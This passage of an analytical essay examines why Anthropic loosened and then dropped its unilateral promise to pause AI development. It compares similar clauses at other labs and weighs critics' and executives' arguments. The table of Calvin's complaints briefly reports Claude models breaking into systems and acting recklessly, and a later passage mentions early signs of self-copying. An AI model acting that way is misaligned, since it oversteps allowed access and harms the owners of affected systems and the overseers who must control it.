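| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | Use equally strong temporary measures or withdraw the model; pause training of anything as capable until security is good enough | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to act |
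| February 2026 | Delay a highly capable model only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close rivals are demonstrably careful | No promise to delay |

Anthropic loosened or dropped several smaller promises before it dropped the main one. In October 2024 it doubled the longest gap between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because teams had been rushing them. In March 2025 it dropped a promise that it would define the tests for level 4 before it had a level 3 model. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for level 3 to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk. Anthropic did not mention competitors when it explained these changes.

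Anthropic did put the level 3 safeguards in place when it first needed them, later that month. According to Anthropic (2026), they included better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and their cost to the company was reasonable. So the policy restrained Anthropic for a while.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. The recommendations for every developer are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

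The strength of this argument depends on how much a lone pause achieves. In Gan's simulation, a lab that held back alone still reduced risk by about a quarter as much as the same restraint would if it bound everyone. Anthropic could reply that whichever company overtook it would be less careful.

In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic adds that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before the trial finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in by the time the stricter levels applied, but politicians had turned their attention to competitiveness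 and growth. Some of the stricter safeguards may also be more than any one company can achieve, since a RAND report describes the highest standard of security for a model's parameters as "currently not possible".

Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals pulled ahead, "has not yet arisen". It gave up its promise to pause before facing that situation, so nobody can know whether it would have kept the promise.

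The new policy still includes two promises to delay "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, but only while it still has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will wait until it is at least as careful as they are. Neither promise applies if a single careless rival is close behind, which is when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race is only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors in July, after four more revisions.

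Anthropic also took on new duties. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and submit some of these reports to outside reviewers. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks rivals already pose, it must explain the comparison and get its board's approval. These duties make it easier for outsiders to spot a reckless decision but give them no power to stop it.

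Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a blog post by an engineer who had recommended the company by name, compares the history of the promise with Anthropic's valuation. The promise was in place when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion and still in place at $183 billion, but it was gone by the end of the month in which the company reached $380 billion. The engineer doesn't claim that one caused the other. The dates are weak evidence, because Anthropic's value was rising so fast that almost anything it did would have coincided with a record valuation.

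The post makes a better argument about conditional promises. In June, Anthropic said it would pause if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. The engineer replies that such a pledge "never has to be kept", because one of them will never pause. That may be too pessimistic, since a law could bind them all. The post also quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The engineer accepts Anthropic's reasoning but worries that the company could drop its most important promise without anyone having to lie.

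### Rival clauses at other companies

OpenAI had adopted a clause about rivals ten months earlier, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. The clause said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also said it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

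The equivalent footnote in Anthropic's May 2025 policy was looser. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was merely on track to cross a dangerous threshold without them, and it set no minimum for what would remain. This difference matters if several companies have such clauses. Suppose four companies have safeguards worth 8 out of 10, and a fifth releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 3. The four can all drop to 3 if they are allowed to match the least careful company, but must stop at 4 or above if each has to stay more protective than that company. Neither rule gives the fifth company a reason to improve.

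Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That month Google removed a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and another executive explained the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win.

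Under its 2025 framework, Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already offers the same help, Meta can argue that its own changes nothing, so it hardly needs an explicit clause about rivals. xAI published a draft policy in February 2025 and promised a final one within three months, but took six. The final limits were already lenient, which left less restraint for competition to weaken. One limit allowed a model to answer up to one in twenty of a set of forbidden questions.

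### Calvin's list and Amodei's

By October 2026, Nathan Calvin had collected nine reasons to doubt that Anthropic was still different from its rivals. Mowshowitz reprints them with Amodei's reply.

| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has its own chip design team and $500 billion in computing deals | Ordinary business, begun before he called for slower progress | The securities filing shows commitments of roughly $800 billion |
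| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, and Anthropic spends heavily on speeding up AI research | The same | Little, without access to internal data |
| It dropped its unilateral promises to slow down or stop | It needed the flexibility | Both versions of the policy are public |
| It wrote a weaker "compliance framework" with nothing binding on models used internally | It needed the flexibility | The framework is public |
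| It told Congress that a misconfiguration, and not misaligned goals, best explained Claude's break-ins, then retreated | Could have handled it better | Anthropic's own later assessment found that the models had acted recklessly |
| It said "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have handled it better | Calvin reports the words but not the speaker |
| It drafted a bill that would override many state laws and make it hard to block a dangerous model | Could have handled it better | The draft leaked |

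Anthropic published a framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law. The company describes its responsible scaling policy, a separate document, as voluntary. Under SB 53, the state can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework. A company therefore has good reason to promise little in the framework, which the state can enforce, and to keep its more ambitious promises in a policy that it can rewrite.

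Amodei answered with his own list of examples from the previous year, all of which he says were commercially costly. They include strict biological safeguards, the delay of Mythos, limits on sales to companies based in China, Anthropic's support for SB 53, and the dispute with the Pentagon. Some of this is easy to confirm. Biologists can see when Fable passes their questions to an older model, and the Pentagon dispute led to two court rulings. Amodei's claim that Anthropic wanted a stronger version of SB 53 is harder to check because legislators and companies negotiate largely in private. Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word that it blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

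Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, saying it could find thousands of unpatched security holes, and gave it only to selected partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. A model of that class became generally available in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters. If an earlier release would have raised revenue by 5% for two months, the delay cost Anthropic nearly $400 million, about twice the value of the Pentagon contract, but nobody outside the company knows the real figure. Tech Trenches reports that, despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got into Mythos through a contractor's access on the day of the announcement.

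At least one of these sacrifices also protects Anthropic's business. Refusing to sell to Chinese companies makes it harder for them to train their own models on Claude's answers.

The two lists hardly contradict each other, because a company can accept a loss now and still refuse to commit itself to a larger one later. Amodei's list consists mostly of sales that Anthropic has already given up, while the most serious items on Calvin's concern what Anthropic has promised to do in future.

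### Slowing down alone

According to Mowshowitz's summary of October's securities filing, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow its progress unless the whole industry did. It also said that its core plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. A month later, Amodei wanted a legal limit on such self-improvement. That is consistent with racing in the meantime, but investors had bought shares in a company that expected to lose if it stopped.

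Yet Anthropic did slow down slightly on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the November essay, in which Amodei says the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety.

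This delay is the best evidence that a company can show more restraint than it has promised, but it didn't affect any model already on sale, so Anthropic will lose revenue only when the next one arrives late. Outsiders can't easily confirm that Anthropic was ready to start in November, because a chip shortage could have caused the same delay. Evaluators with an employee's access might be able to confirm it.

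Some critics think six weeks is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. Amodei still rejects a general pause, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is weaker than the one from 2023 because it depends on Anthropic's opinion rather than on whether the company meets a published standard.

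### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to late summer 2026 and came to lead a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh argues that good intentions made the company race harder, because people who believe Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead. According to Zarkesh, they then find it easier to justify a compromise on safety, and they demand a very strong case for any decision that might let a rival catch up.

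Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities. It then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Besides the promise to pause, Zarkesh cites zero data retention, under which a supplier doesn't keep what a business customer sends. Anthropic withdrew this arrangement, then restored it under competitive pressure.

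The letter also describes an effect that the models of AI races leave out. Anthropic justifies being in front by its distrust of whoever else might lead, which gives its staff a reason to keep distrusting OpenAI and China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity is fixed, and halving it lets the leader take up to twice as much care. If Zarkesh is right, racing keeps enmity high. A distrustful company may reject a fair proposal for a shared limit because a competitor made it. Zarkesh wants Anthropic to treat OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures as "a true olive branch", while accepting that OpenAI may favour this measure partly out of self-interest.

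Zarkesh saw the company from inside and gives it a lot of credit, including for the delayed training run, so the criticism deserves more weight than a rival's complaint. Zarkesh says Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and that Chinese developers learned from Anthropic's models. But the letter can't establish that Anthropic made the race faster overall, because OpenAI and Google had strong reasons to do that work anyway and nobody can observe how fast they would have gone without Anthropic.

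### Telling the explanations apart

Competition is the simplest explanation for why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and Anthropic gives this explanation too. It also fits the kinds of promise Anthropic kept, since a company can publish risk reports without falling behind but could lose its lead during a long pause. Competition alone doesn't explain why Anthropic then delayed its next model when its rivals were only months behind.

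Better knowledge of the risks explains some of the smaller changes. In 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that early signs that a model could copy itself didn't require level 3 safeguards after all. But what it learned about biology made it less sure that its models were safe, and by September 2026 Amodei thought the dangers called for slower progress. If knowledge had been the main influence, the promise to pause should have become stronger.

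Government inaction probably mattered more than direct political pressure. Anthropic had made a promise that it expected governments to help it keep, and without regulation it was left to keep that promise alone. The new policy took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, which looks suspicious, but the policy deals with catastrophic risks rather than the military uses in dispute, and Anthropic rejected the ultimatum two days later.

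The 2023 promise was also badly drafted, because it committed Anthropic to standards the company hadn't written yet. If the highest of them had turned out to be impossible to meet, Anthropic would have had to stop indefinitely, which may not be what anyone there intended. It could have fixed the drafting without abandoning the idea, by promising to pause for up to a year, or until an outside reviewer was satisfied, whatever its rivals did.

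Comparing promises that differ in only one of these respects would help show why they lapse. If vague promises lapse even when keeping them would not put the developer at a disadvantage, the drafting is probably the cause, but if clear ones lapse when keeping them would, competition is the likelier cause. The evidence from the few clear promises that have put developers at a disadvantage so far is mixed. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use and lost the contract, while Google gave up its pledge on weapons. Internal documents would be better evidence, because drafts and board papers could show whether a revision began after a rival's release, a test result or an election.

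A law that bound every frontier developer would provide another test. If Anthropic then restored an unconditional promise to pause, competition had probably been the main obstacle. If it still refused, there must be another reason. The delayed training run may provide evidence sooner. If the security work isn't finished by January, Anthropic will have to choose between waiting longer and starting anyway, perhaps just after a competitor has released a better model.
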